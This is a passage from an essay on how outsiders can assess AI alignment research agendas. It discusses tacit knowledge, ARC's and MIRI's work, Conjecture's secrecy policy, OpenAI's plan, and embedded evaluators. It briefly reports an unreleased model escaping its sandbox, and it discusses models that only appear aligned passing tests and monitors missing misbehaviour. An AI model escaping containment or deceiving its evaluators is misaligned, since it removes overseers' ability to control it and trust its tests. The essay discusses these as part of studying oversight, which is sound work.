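Those conversations took place on a chat server that MIRI had set up, with further comments in Google Docs. They became public because several people worked to turn the logs into posts. Most private discussions aren't written up this way, and some researchers also deliberately withhold ideas they think would be dangerous to publish.

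Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to" from the AI safety community, and sensibly respond to a recent book by Yudkowsky and Soares instead. The complaint would be stronger against a single agenda, since a community whose members disagree has no reason to share one argument.

### The case for waiting

Some proponents think leaving things unwritten can be the right decision. Wentworth gave the fullest defense of this view in 2023, when he replied to a summary and critique of natural abstractions by Erik Jenner and two colleagues.

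One criticism was that Wentworth's theorems describe infinite limits, while real minds form abstractions about finite systems. Wentworth fully agreed. He knew he needed finite approximations but not how best to handle them, so he had written proof sketches at the level of precision he expected to survive in the eventual theory. His rule is to add formality only when it's the right kind.

He also distinguished finding the truth from being able to defend yourself. He said academics have incentives to make their work far more defensible than is good for truth-seeking. He was trying to get the right pieces quickly, so he needed other people to understand the parts he thought he understood. He didn't need to help them find mistakes where he already thought the formality was wrong.

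When critics questioned whether a theory of abstraction is a necessary first step for the theory of agents, Wentworth replied that he didn't think this should be "externally-legibly clear" yet, meaning clear to an outsider from what is public. To see it, he said, people would need to spend a lot of time trying and failing to solve the problems themselves, and repeatedly find that they needed a proper model of abstraction. He gave a similar answer about the shortage of experiments. He said he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not necessarily evidence that outsiders could assess. He was still working out the details, and it's hard to tell whether an experiment on those measures the right thing.

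In an Alignment Forum discussion about reviewing alignment research, one participant raised a related worry, that reviewers would put too much pressure on researchers to choose paths that are clear and simple to justify. If attention and money go to plans that reviewers can check, perhaps nobody will work on problems whose solutions start out vague. The same participant thought early review was useful when an agenda relies on specific assumptions, which seems right because reviewers then have something definite to assess.

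Jenner agreed with a lot of this, and admitted to having added things to past papers purely to make the papers defensible. But Jenner thought that even someone who cared only about the truth would benefit from being more precise than Wentworth was. Precise people don't have to drift towards the wrong questions, and people can also fail in the opposite way, by thinking about important problems all the time and never getting a concrete result that anyone can use.

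One of their technical disagreements shows what precision can do. In one of Wentworth's formulations, a natural abstraction is information that many parts of a system carry redundantly. In a solid object made of a thousand particles, you can infer roughly where the object is from any one particle's position, so you could forget one position and recover the location from the others. But if you describe the same object by its centre of mass and the particles' positions relative to that centre, you lose the location when you forget the centre, because the relative positions contain no information about it. Whether the location counts as redundant therefore depends on which variables you choose.

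Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred choice of variables. Things mostly affect their neighbours, so it makes sense to describe the world patch by patch rather than with variables that mix distant patches. Jenner tried to restate this as an exact argument and found two problems. Descriptions that use the centre of mass seem reasonable, but they involve every particle. Also, many small local changes of variables in overlapping neighbourhoods combine into a change that involves many variables. Jenner didn't claim these problems were fatal, but they leave a gap in the argument that was much harder to see when the argument was just "physics is local".

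Wentworth conceded that Jenner's instincts about the finite case might be better than his, since that case had turned out to be harder than he expected when he wrote most of the posts. He also withdrew a claim about when abstractions will be low-dimensional (roughly, short summaries). He had based it on intuitions from physics, without a proof, and now thought it "arguably not true in general at all".

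Wentworth's rule about formality is a good guide to when to write a proof, but it doesn't justify leaving readers unsure how finished the results are. Jenner hadn't realized from the posts that Wentworth saw the results as sketches to be carried over to a finite theory, and thought most of Wentworth's writing suggested that much of the theoretical work was done. Wentworth could have prevented this by saying beside each theorem how finished he thought it was.

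### Know-how and the TEA laser

Wentworth's remark about trying and failing is an appeal to tacit knowledge, which people use without having put it into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right, and for a given lean, the radius of the turn grows with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who memorizes it will still fall off. Polanyi thought that scientists also depend on skills like this, and that apprentices learn them by working alongside a master, who may not be aware of having them.

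The sociologist Harry Collins studied this in the early 1970s by looking at laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new kind of powerful gas laser built by a Canadian defense laboratory. He interviewed scientists at laboratories in Britain and later in North America, and asked where they had got their information and whether their lasers worked.

He found no laboratory that had succeeded using only written sources. The successful ones had all been in personal contact with people who had built a working laser. Talking to a go-between who knew about the design but hadn't built a working laser wasn't enough, and some laboratories failed even after talking to people who had. Scientists left things out partly to keep them from rivals and partly because they didn't know which details mattered. For example, the leads between a capacitor and the electrodes had to be short, but an ordinary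 circuit diagram doesn't show wire length.

Some of this carries over to alignment agendas. Wentworth isn't engaging in special pleading when he says his posts can't convey everything he has learned, since physicists couldn't copy a laser from its published description either. Collins's go-betweens also give us reason to be wary of learning an agenda from someone who has only read about it. And a proponent may sincerely believe that a text is complete when it omits a necessary detail, like the length of the laser's leads.

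But a TEA laser visibly works or doesn't, so a laboratory that hadn't acquired the skill found out when it switched the machine on. The Canadians had also shown that there was a skill to acquire. Nobody has yet used an agenda to align an AI much smarter than people, so a proponent's unwritten knowledge can't be knowledge of how to do that. At most, it's a good sense of which problems matter and which approaches will fail, and most agendas have no test that would show who has it.

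Another of Collins's cases is closer to this. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and didn't find any. They couldn't tell whether their detectors were good enough without knowing whether there were waves of that strength to find, and they needed a good detector to know that. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. Someone who works on an agenda's problems for a year and comes away unconvinced is in much the same position, because the proponent can always say that they didn't learn the skill.

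### The homework exercises

Ngo and Yudkowsky had this argument in September 2021. It was about expected utility theory, in which an agent gives each possible outcome a value u and a probability p that depends on the action a, and takes the action with the highest total:

EU(a) = Σ p(outcome | a) × u(outcome)

Yudkowsky expects any AI capable enough to save the world to choose plans in roughly this way by default, which is a large part of why he thinks such an AI would be dangerous. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky was trusting an abstraction too much, and asked what the values are supposed to be attached to in a human.

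Yudkowsky answered that to have the concept as he has it, "you would have to do homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". His best suggestion was to repeat one exercise a few dozen times: take an agent whose choices allegedly don't fit the theory, and work out how to pump money out of it. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap they like. If they start with an apple, they will pay to swap it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple. They then have an apple again, but are three pence poorer.

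This is a perfectly good exercise, and anyone can check the answer. It teaches that inconsistent preferences lead to losses. Yudkowsky's claim about AI also needs a step from that lesson to how trained systems will turn out, and he didn't suggest an exercise for that step. He added that if someone told him how some homework would change his mind, he would save time by changing it right away. That may work for Yudkowsky, but anyone else who did the same would be accepting the conclusion on trust, and the point of having other people do the exercises is that they might not reach it.

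The conversation also shows that the missing information can be as small as what one word refers to. Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money for the sake of honour. Yudkowsky answered that "you" might be able to see honour as helping to navigate towards a goal. Ngo took "you" to mean the agent, and objected that people often don't see their principles that way. They argued for about ten minutes before Ngo realized that "you" meant somebody watching the agent. A reader of a finished essay couldn't have asked Yudkowsky what he meant.

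Ngo then asked for successful predictions. He thought a deep theory should have made some surprising ones, and that people easily overestimate how well a beautiful theory fits the data they already have. Yudkowsky said the theory predicts that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation blocks someone's way of making money, they will look for a way around it. Ngo found these too easy. Yudkowsky compared this to rejecting evolutionary psychology because its most obvious success, that people enjoy sex, sounds like common sense. He said he would have loved detailed advance predictions too, but there were only two examples of general optimizers to learn from, humans and natural selection. He added that people who refuse to reason from those end up relying on some other theory without admitting it.

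In the follow-up discussion, Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was holding the theory to the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity led to the discovery of Neptune, but nobody expects calculus to lead to such a discovery. The right question about calculus is how we know that the planets move as the equations describe. Ngo said that he first wanted to know whether the abstraction made sense at all. If George Soros told him that Soros's theory of reflexivity predicted some event, he couldn't check, because the theory isn't defined well enough for anyone else to derive predictions from it. Ideally, Yudkowsky would explain the whole abstraction. Since that was so difficult, Ngo had asked for predictions as a backup, to help him tell "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".

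Ngo has the stronger argument, because Yudkowsky's claim that future AI systems will resemble the mathematics of expected utility is a claim about the world. Yudkowsky is right that the mathematics itself doesn't need a successful prediction, like that of Neptune, to support it. But he also says that a fallible person can derive almost anything from a theory by reasoning badly, and, as Ngo pointed out, they were arguing about whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions correctly.

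A reader of the debate did better than Yudkowsky at making advance predictions. The reader offered a class of predictions about bacteria, which can often make the same resource in several ways. The obvious prediction is that a bacterium shouldn't waste energy turning A into B and then back into A. The reader hadn't seen any results on whether the less obvious ones hold, and offered them as real advance predictions. This suggests that other people can learn to use at least part of the theory, and that that part can be written down.

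In a later conversation on the EA Forum, Yudkowsky described science in terms similar to Polanyi's, saying that real science passes from mentor to student in rare lineages and that a country can spend heavily on universities and journals without getting any. Ngo kept looking for an experiment on which they would disagree. He proposed giving someone at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then quizzing them against the language model GPT-3. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks, and that a fair test would have the person read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and practise writing more of them. When Ngo asked what share of people could beat GPT-3 after a month with the textbook, Yudkowsky replied with a shrug. His objection to the test was reasonable, but it left them without an experiment on which they disagreed.

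### Telling know-how from mistaken confidence

People with real know-how and people who are just overconfident can both say "you'd see it if you had done the work". A few kinds of evidence can help tell them apart, and none requires anyone to write the knowledge down.

One way to test this know-how is to look at predictions, as Ngo wanted to, provided that they depend on it. In September 2021, Yudkowsky said he expected advanced AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialized. That November he softened this, saying he "would not be the least bit surprised" if it happened. Companies have since sold driverless taxi rides in several cities. He also said he wouldn't be surprised by online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation, and those now exist. Neither guess is much of a test of his understanding of expected utility, because neither follows from it. He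 stressed at the time that the dates and order of inventions are very hard to predict. That's fair, so critics should ask for predictions about what he does claim to understand, such as which safety methods will fail and how.

Another kind of evidence is whether newcomers can learn the skill. It is convincing when a newcomer trains with the proponent and then produces something outsiders can recognize as a success, such as a theorem or an experimental result. It's less convincing if only the proponent can judge, since the newcomer may just have learned to agree, but even that can show that there is a stable view to learn. When Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on whether moderately capable AI might transform the economy for a while before dangerous AI arrived, Yudkowsky said he didn't feel confident about this. Soares, who was moderating, suggested that Yudkowsky's model in fact gave pretty high confidence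 that humanity wouldn't pass slowly through such a period. Yudkowsky resisted, but two months later he added a note to the transcript saying that he had understated his confidence and would be very pleasantly surprised by five years of it. Soares had guessed Yudkowsky's considered view better than Yudkowsky had in the moment, so he had learned something from working with him, though this doesn't show that the view is correct.

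Agreement between people who trained separately is better evidence, because they are less likely to have picked up the same mistake from each other. Natural abstractions has an example. A physicist who read the 2023 critique was working on how to divide the quantum state of the universe into branches, and looked for variables that many separate systems record redundantly. The physicist's field had also faced the problem of which variables to use, and several researchers in it had settled on the same answer as Wentworth, that locality in space picks them out. So Wentworth's instinct about locality isn't just a personal quirk. But the agreement doesn't resolve Jenner's objections, and it has no bearing on whether human values are natural abstractions.

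There is also a selection effect. Most people who spend years on an agenda's problems were already attracted to it, and those who stop believing in it tend to leave. Someone who learned the work from the inside, left unconvinced and explained why can tell outsiders a lot.

### A year inside ARC

David Matolcsi worked at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi 2025) describes the agenda and his reasons for doubting it in three posts. Soon after joining, he noticed that ARC hadn't written down many of the key questions it was working on, and he volunteered to fix this, with ARC's support. But he never managed to present the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood them best, so he kept putting the job off until he understood them better. He thinks this is a big part of why ARC published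 so little about its agenda. He wrote the posts after he left, when waiting would only have made his understanding worse.

ARC wants to find explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. The explanations would be in a mathematical language that ARC hopes to create, and people wouldn't be able to read them. A computer would search for them while the network trains. ARC could then use them to estimate the probability of very rare disasters, or to notice when a network produces a normal-looking result for an abnormal reason.

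Matolcsi's biggest worry is about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and an explanation has to take this as given. But it mustn't also take as given that the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to, because that behavior could be deceptive. ARC's plan, as he understood it, was for the search for explanations to select what to explain within a limited computing budget. He saw no way to ensure that it selected well. For example, a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity explains both. The search might then use up its budget rediscovering gravity and never get to the behavior that could be deceptive.

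A careful outsider might have thought of this objection, but Matolcsi could also report how the team dealt with it. He says they often shelved hard questions until they had solved the problem of unexplained facts, on which they were making no real progress. He reports that ARC studied small networks, such as ones that find the second-largest number in a list, largely to get around the unexplained facts for the time being. In the published work, the choice of tasks looks like an ordinary first step. ARC's central principle also implies that the Hadamard conjecture, a statement about grids of plus and minus ones that most mathematicians believe, has a simple explanation if it is true. Matolcsi reports that the team had failed to find one. He says people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20% chance of working, while he puts it at about zero.

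He also warns that when he says ARC has no solution to a problem, somebody there may have proposed one that he couldn't understand. A sceptical reader could conclude from this alone that he never acquired the know-how.

The replies make that hard to believe. On its website, ARC recommends the posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. A researcher still at ARC first suggested that the agenda could be valuable without solving the problem of unexplained facts. After discussing it with others, the researcher decided that Matolcsi was basically right that no realistic application could avoid the problem. Outsiders can recognize this kind of success because the people with the supposed know-how changed their minds.

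Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026 and answered Matolcsi in detail. Some of what Matolcsi had described was out of date. ARC no longer treats facts like "a queen is worth nine pawns" as unexplainable. It now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and to take only facts about the outside world as given. It has also changed what it means by an explanation. Previously, a program estimated a quantity X with the help of an explanation π, written G(X | π), and somebody had to decide which facts π should cover. The new version, Gₘ(X | π), adds a computing budget m. The explanation covers the structure the network has learned, and is about as large as the network. It leaves out unimportant details, which the program handles by using more of m. Christiano thinks this mostly removes the problem of choosing what to explain, except for facts about the outside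 world.

He also said that Matolcsi had taken a risk in describing ARC's view of that problem, since ARC "didn't really have a clear view in 2025". If so, Matolcsi's difficulty in stating the view wasn't entirely due to a failure to absorb what Christiano and Xu knew, because ARC had no settled view on this question. As a newcomer, he couldn't tell this even after more than a year in the same office.

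ARC's agenda now has something closer to a laser test. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, calls it a "specific and falsifiable technical bet". You can estimate how often a chess program wins after losing its queen by making it play many games. When the true rate is near 50%, 10,000 games typically get you within about half a percentage point, and halving the error takes four times as many games. ARC conjectures that a calculation based on how the program works can always improve faster than this as you give it more computing power. Anyone can compare the two methods on the same network. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if the bet fails, there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

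The test covers only the part about explanations. Christiano says it shouldn't be at all obvious to readers that good explanations would solve the heart of the alignment problem, and that his own confidence comes from having thought about alignment for a very long time. On that claim, outsiders still have to rely on his judgement or wait for the longer posts he has promised. Matolcsi can't help them with the new version either, because he says he no longer follows the work closely enough to engage with it.

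## What can outsiders know about agendas kept secret or pursued inside AI companies?

Matolcsi published what he had learned inside ARC, and ARC now recommends his posts. Outsiders get much less help when an organisation has decided to keep its research private. Two alignment organisations, MIRI and Conjecture, announced and explained such decisions, and later said how the work had gone. The large AI companies' alignment agendas are harder to identify because the companies publish a great deal, much of it about other things.

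### MIRI's undisclosed research

MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. The policy covered a new line of research that MIRI had begun in 2017 alongside its older work on agent foundations.

Many of Soares's reasons for keeping MIRI's research private had little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-finished ideas takes time. He compared its research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with discoveries about electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations. Soares thought most researchers would do better to wait until MIRI's ideas could be stated as compactly. He also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers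 and deeply misunderstood their motivation, and concluded that they weren't getting much from his explanations.

Soares explained the danger of publishing with two examples from mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each number, so the square root of 2 might come out as "between 1.41 and 1.42". This makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't help anyone calculate faster. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though you can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability. He argued that MIRI should publish a theory of alignment as widely as possible if it turned out to be like interval arithmetic, but that publishing one like probability theory might help people build dangerous AI sooner. He didn't think anyone could tell in advance which kind it would be.

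The worry also got in the way of the research. Soares said he and others flinched away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through. Researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish.

These are sensible reasons for keeping early work private, but they don't give outsiders any reason to think the work is good. Soares said openly that he was trying to convey what he believed, "but not necessarily why". He expected the secrecy to have substantial drawbacks for MIRI, which would get less feedback, and for donors, who would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved their money.

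Outsiders could still assess the general strategy. MIRI said it was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train modern neural networks. It said it wanted new foundations for optimization that would be transparent from the start. A critic could reply that ordinary networks can be made safe enough, or that nobody would finish an alternative in time, but could not check whether MIRI had found a promising one. Soares also said he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of an older MIRI problem, about how an agent can justify building a successor that reasons as it does. Outsiders can recognise that kind of result as a success, but he said only that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

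They could also see how many people MIRI was hiring. In its *2018 in review* (2019), MIRI reported three more research staff since its 2017 fundraiser, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, and expected six to eight hires by the end of 2019. Outsiders learned little from this. One commenter later wrote that about all they knew was that there had been a non-public agenda involving Haskell programmers. Hiring shows that an organisation is serious about a project, but it doesn't show whether the project will succeed.

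In 2018, Soares wrote that nobody involved in the project expected the research to die soon. In December 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. His 2018 forecast is one of the few claims about the project that outsiders could eventually check, and its failure is a reason to trust MIRI's private confidence a little less. However, MIRI reported the project's failure plainly when hardly anyone outside could have noticed it.

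The announcement taught other researchers very little about the approach. Soares didn't know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. Another team trying something similar might do better if MIRI's execution was the problem, but should avoid the approach if the theory was wrong. Outsiders couldn't investigate the cause without the technical details.

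Readers couldn't fill the gap from MIRI's published papers either, since MIRI warned that its public work was "unrepresentative" of its research as a whole. Some readers misunderstood even the general announcement. One thought MIRI had mostly dropped its older kind of research, and was told in reply that MIRI was scaling back only the directions it had started in 2017.

### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

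Conjecture, a London alignment start-up, took a narrower approach in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). An infohazard is information that does harm if it spreads. The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. Conjecture labels each project public, private or secret. Staff may share private projects with particular groups, and secret ones only with people on a written list.

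Simple arithmetic explains the lists. If each of n people keeps every secret with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that nobody leaks is pⁿ. For 30 people, that chance is about 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable. So even a 30-person company with very careful staff has about one chance in four of a leak if it tells everyone everything.

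Conjecture's policy covers more than technical results. The company considers it hazardous for outsiders to learn even that it is interested in using a published technique to train networks faster. Ideally, staff who don't need to know about the secret projects wouldn't know how many there are. People working on secret and private projects are supposed to share information by word of mouth where possible, which makes leaks less likely but leaves less to publish if the danger passes.

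Conjecture's secrecy policy included a useful protection for outsiders. Staff who were asked directly were supposed to say that they were following such a policy and explain why, so an outsider could at least learn that something was missing. But one reader complained that the policy was mostly about process. Apart from giving five examples, it left project leaders and Connor Leahy, the chief executive and "infohazard coordinator", to decide what counted as dangerous.

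Critics could assess Conjecture's public research much more easily than its private research. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published in 2023 by anonymous authors who include a technical AI safety researcher, covers both. Conjecture had published its early work, such as a long post describing language models as simulators of whatever process might have produced their text. The critics could therefore say which claims they found helpful, which weren't new, and which lacked a rigorous argument.

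Conjecture's founders could also be specific about the early work. In *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the company's first eight months, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) wrote that most of their efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They said experienced researchers hadn't found the simulators post helpful, and that a paper proposing a new basic unit for understanding neural networks then had negligible practical use. A reader can compare these judgements with the posts and decide whether they are too harsh.

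Conjecture then moved to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems of limited ability that reason in humanlike ways. The critics thought the project was extremely ambitious, so its value depended on how Conjecture would carry it out, but Conjecture was withholding its plans under its policy. They doubted it would work but couldn't identify a step that would fail. On its website, Conjecture describes building cognitive emulation on top of its own language models. Readers can learn the aim and the starting point from this description, but little about the steps in between.

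*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* recommends that Conjecture publish more technical detail unless it has a concrete hazard in mind, in which case it should show the details to a small group of trusted researchers. This seems right, and it wouldn't have required a new policy, because Conjecture already allowed outsiders on its lists for secret projects. The critics also note that only the coordinator can see every project. Conjecture's own staff might therefore be unable to judge its strategy, much like outsiders.

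By November 2022, Leahy and colleagues knew of no other organisation that had publicly committed to a policy like Conjecture's, and of only one that had adopted one privately. Anthropic staff said in a LessWrong discussion that the company decides case by case, weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases.

### The challenge to publish plans

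OpenAI published a short account of its approach to alignment research in August 2022. That December, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote a post about it on behalf of Yudkowsky, with Soares's endorsement. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan but thought it very important that OpenAI had one and had made it public, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same.

Bensinger argued that writing a plan forces a company to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice that two of them conflict or that new evidence has undermined one. The plan can branch depending on what the company learns. It can also be vague where details might reveal how to make AI more capable, or where a good but strange idea might put people off for good if they first met it in a short public document. It only has to be much more concrete than a promise to be especially careful once the company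 has built AGI.

MIRI asked for this four years after it stopped disclosing most of its own research, but its 2018 announcement had roughly met the standard. The announcement gave the assumptions, the general direction and the reason for hope, and left out the technical details. Nobody outside could check MIRI's progress, though, which shows the standard's limits.

Yudkowsky's impression was that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, not even a secret one. A commenter found it hard to believe that either company did so little strategic thinking, but would have been less surprised if they had no consensus or no clearly written document. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart. Other commenters asked why MIRI hadn't sent the companies a draft. Bensinger replied that people should feel free to criticise AI companies without checking with them first, and offered to add the companies' replies to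 the post. That approach is reasonable for criticism of a published plan, but it works less well for a claim that no plan exists, because only people inside the company can check it.

### What critics could do with OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's plan was to build and align an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. People would check the system's work, and OpenAI expected checking it to be substantially easier than producing it. OpenAI admitted that the least capable system able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it wasn't properly aligned.

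One detailed critique on the EA Forum argued that such a system would also help people build dangerous AI. Some invented numbers show what the plan needs. Suppose people are 10 years from knowing how to align a very powerful AI and 8 years from being able to build one. If AI assistants double the speed of both kinds of work, the times become 5 years and 4 years, and the dangerous system still comes first. If they make alignment research A times faster and AI development C times faster, alignment comes first only when

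10/A < 8/C

so A has to be more than 1.25 times C. The critic expected the advantage to go the other way, because unaligned systems are easier to build.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, had already discussed this problem. He thought that by the time AI could contribute much to alignment research, it would be automating machine learning research anyway, so OpenAI's work on an alignment assistant wouldn't change the overall pace. If he was right, the plan wouldn't make things worse. But it would succeed only if the assistants also helped alignment enough to close the gap, which his reply didn't show.

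The critic also questioned whether people could check the AI's work. Alignment researchers disagree about which existing research is valuable, so they might not recognise a good proposal from an AI. The critic thought that an AI able to help with every part of the problem would nearly be an AGI itself, because it would have to understand human goals, advanced engineering and adversarial behaviour very well. There might then be very little time between the first useful assistant and the first dangerous system.

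The critic's objection most relevant to judging an agenda was that OpenAI didn't say how it would know the plan had failed. OpenAI promised to push its methods as far as possible and document how they succeed or fail, but a model that only appears aligned could pass the tests, and OpenAI might then scale it up. The critic would have been more confident if OpenAI had committed to using its AI assistants to develop tools that detect deception inside a model.

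The critic could tie each of these objections to something OpenAI had written or had left out of a specific argument. Nobody could do that with cognitive emulation. OpenAI's plan was a blog post with large gaps, but even a plan like that gives critics a lot to respond to.

### Agendas, safety policies and model reports

AI companies now publish far more about safety than they did in 2022. A reader looking for an alignment agenda has to distinguish it from safety policies and model reports. A safety policy describes what a company will do to limit danger, such as the tests it will run or the point at which it will stop training a model. A model report gives the test results for one system. An agenda gives a reason to expect that a line of research will work, which safety policies and model reports need not do. A company can therefore follow an excellent safety policy without having an agenda.

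OpenAI's recent documents are mostly about policy. Its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company's safety practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI still bases its handling of the most serious risks on its older Preparedness Framework.

Events then changed what OpenAI was doing. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

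A threshold that a company sets in advance is roughly what Bensinger meant by a branching plan. Outsiders can ask whether Astra reached the threshold and whether OpenAI then did what it had promised. But the threshold concerns what a model can do, so reaching it doesn't show that an approach to alignment has failed. An agenda would need its own threshold, such as a result that would persuade OpenAI to stop relying on AI to do alignment research.

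In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument about risk, backed by evidence, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes its guidelines as early and expects them to change. Critics could challenge a published safety case step by step, but it would cover a particular training run and wouldn't have to defend the wider agenda.

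OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. Researchers contain the model in a sandbox while they develop it. When OpenAI starts using it internally, staff test its alignment and monitor it closely, and once it is public they add protections against misuse and misalignment at scale. These safeguards are worth having whether or not the 2022 plan was right, so a critic can learn little from them about OpenAI's current agenda. Elsewhere, OpenAI says it will keep pursuing "technical solutions to alignment and monitoring", a description that fits almost any agenda.

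Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published by Rohin Shah and colleagues in April 2025, is much closer to an agenda. They want to train models to be aligned, with AI helping people judge the models' work, and to monitor and restrict the models in case the training fails. They assume that AI abilities won't make large sudden jumps as computing power and research effort grow, so they can test their methods on each generation and leave much more powerful systems for later. A critic who expects something like Soares's sharp left turn can dispute that assumption and see which parts of the plan depend on it.

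Anthropic set out its general approach in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023, three months after MIRI's challenge. The document describes scenarios ranging from one in which alignment is fairly easy to one in which it is practically impossible. In the worst scenario, Anthropic says, its role would be to gather evidence that nobody can make advanced AI safe and to raise the alarm. The plan depends on the scenario, but it's hard to know when to change course. Anthropic itself warns that the worst scenario might look like a good one until very powerful AI exists.

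### Judging companies from what they publish

Outsiders can also learn what companies are working on by counting their papers. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the category that fitted it best. About 39% were about improving human feedback, a category that includes iterated amplification, and 24% were about understanding the internal workings of neural networks. None were about controlling AI systems that might be misaligned.

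A zero in this count doesn't mean nobody was working on the topic. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies may keep safety research private because it would help competitors or foreign governments, or because nobody wants to write the paper. They tried to adjust for this by asking which kinds of research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. That is a reasonable way to guess where unpublished work might be, but it can't show that the work exists. Less than a year after the period they covered, Google DeepMind described monitoring and restricting possibly misaligned models as a main part of its approach.

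Even a perfect count of papers would show only where the effort goes. Two companies could publish the same number of papers on how networks work internally for different reasons. One might want to catch a deceptive model before releasing it, and the other to redesign the model's goals. A critic who thinks catching deception is feasible but redesigning goals isn't would need to know which company had which aim.

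In the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a panel of experts gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+. No company got more than a D for "existential safety", which includes its strategy for keeping very powerful AI under control. The experts rely on public information and companies' answers to a survey, so a low grade is good evidence that a company hasn't shown it has a convincing strategy, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't have one. A company that thinks its grade is unfair can partly address this by publishing more.

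### Evaluators inside the companies

If a company can't safely publish its plans, it could let some outsiders see them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

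In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This should help a lot with models and safeguards. If OpenAI says it monitors its models closely, an evaluator with enough access can check how often the monitor misses something, and can publish the answer without explaining how to evade the monitor. Redactions do less damage here because the conclusion is useful even without some of the details.

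Assessing an agenda is different from checking safeguards. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. An examiner can discover that a bank has too little capital without judging its long-term strategy. An evaluator could likewise confirm that Anthropic's safeguards work as described without having a view on whether its research will lead to aligned superhuman AI. At OpenAI, an evaluator would also need an agreed scope that includes the research strategy. If the most important step in the argument is confidential, readers of a redacted report may learn only that the evaluator found it convincing.

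Evaluators could still answer some simple questions that outsiders have been guessing about since 2022, such as whether the company has a written alignment plan, when somebody last revised it, and whether it names any result that would make the company change course. They could also ask several senior researchers to describe the plan separately and report whether the descriptions agree. None of this would reveal a dangerous technique. Only someone who understands the research in depth could judge whether the plan is good, and Matolcsi still wasn't sure he understood ARC's research after working there for more than a year.

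## Who has authority to say what an agenda claims?

An evaluator who asks several researchers to describe their organisation's plan may well hear several different plans, and someone then has to decide which description counts. The obvious candidates are what the agenda's originator says today, what the originator published, what the people now doing the work say, and the version most readers know. These usually agree closely enough that nobody has to choose. They can differ, though, because originators change their minds or forget what they wrote, researchers on the same agenda have different reasons for working on it, and a popular version can leave out the part that matters.

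### A claim Christiano no longer makes

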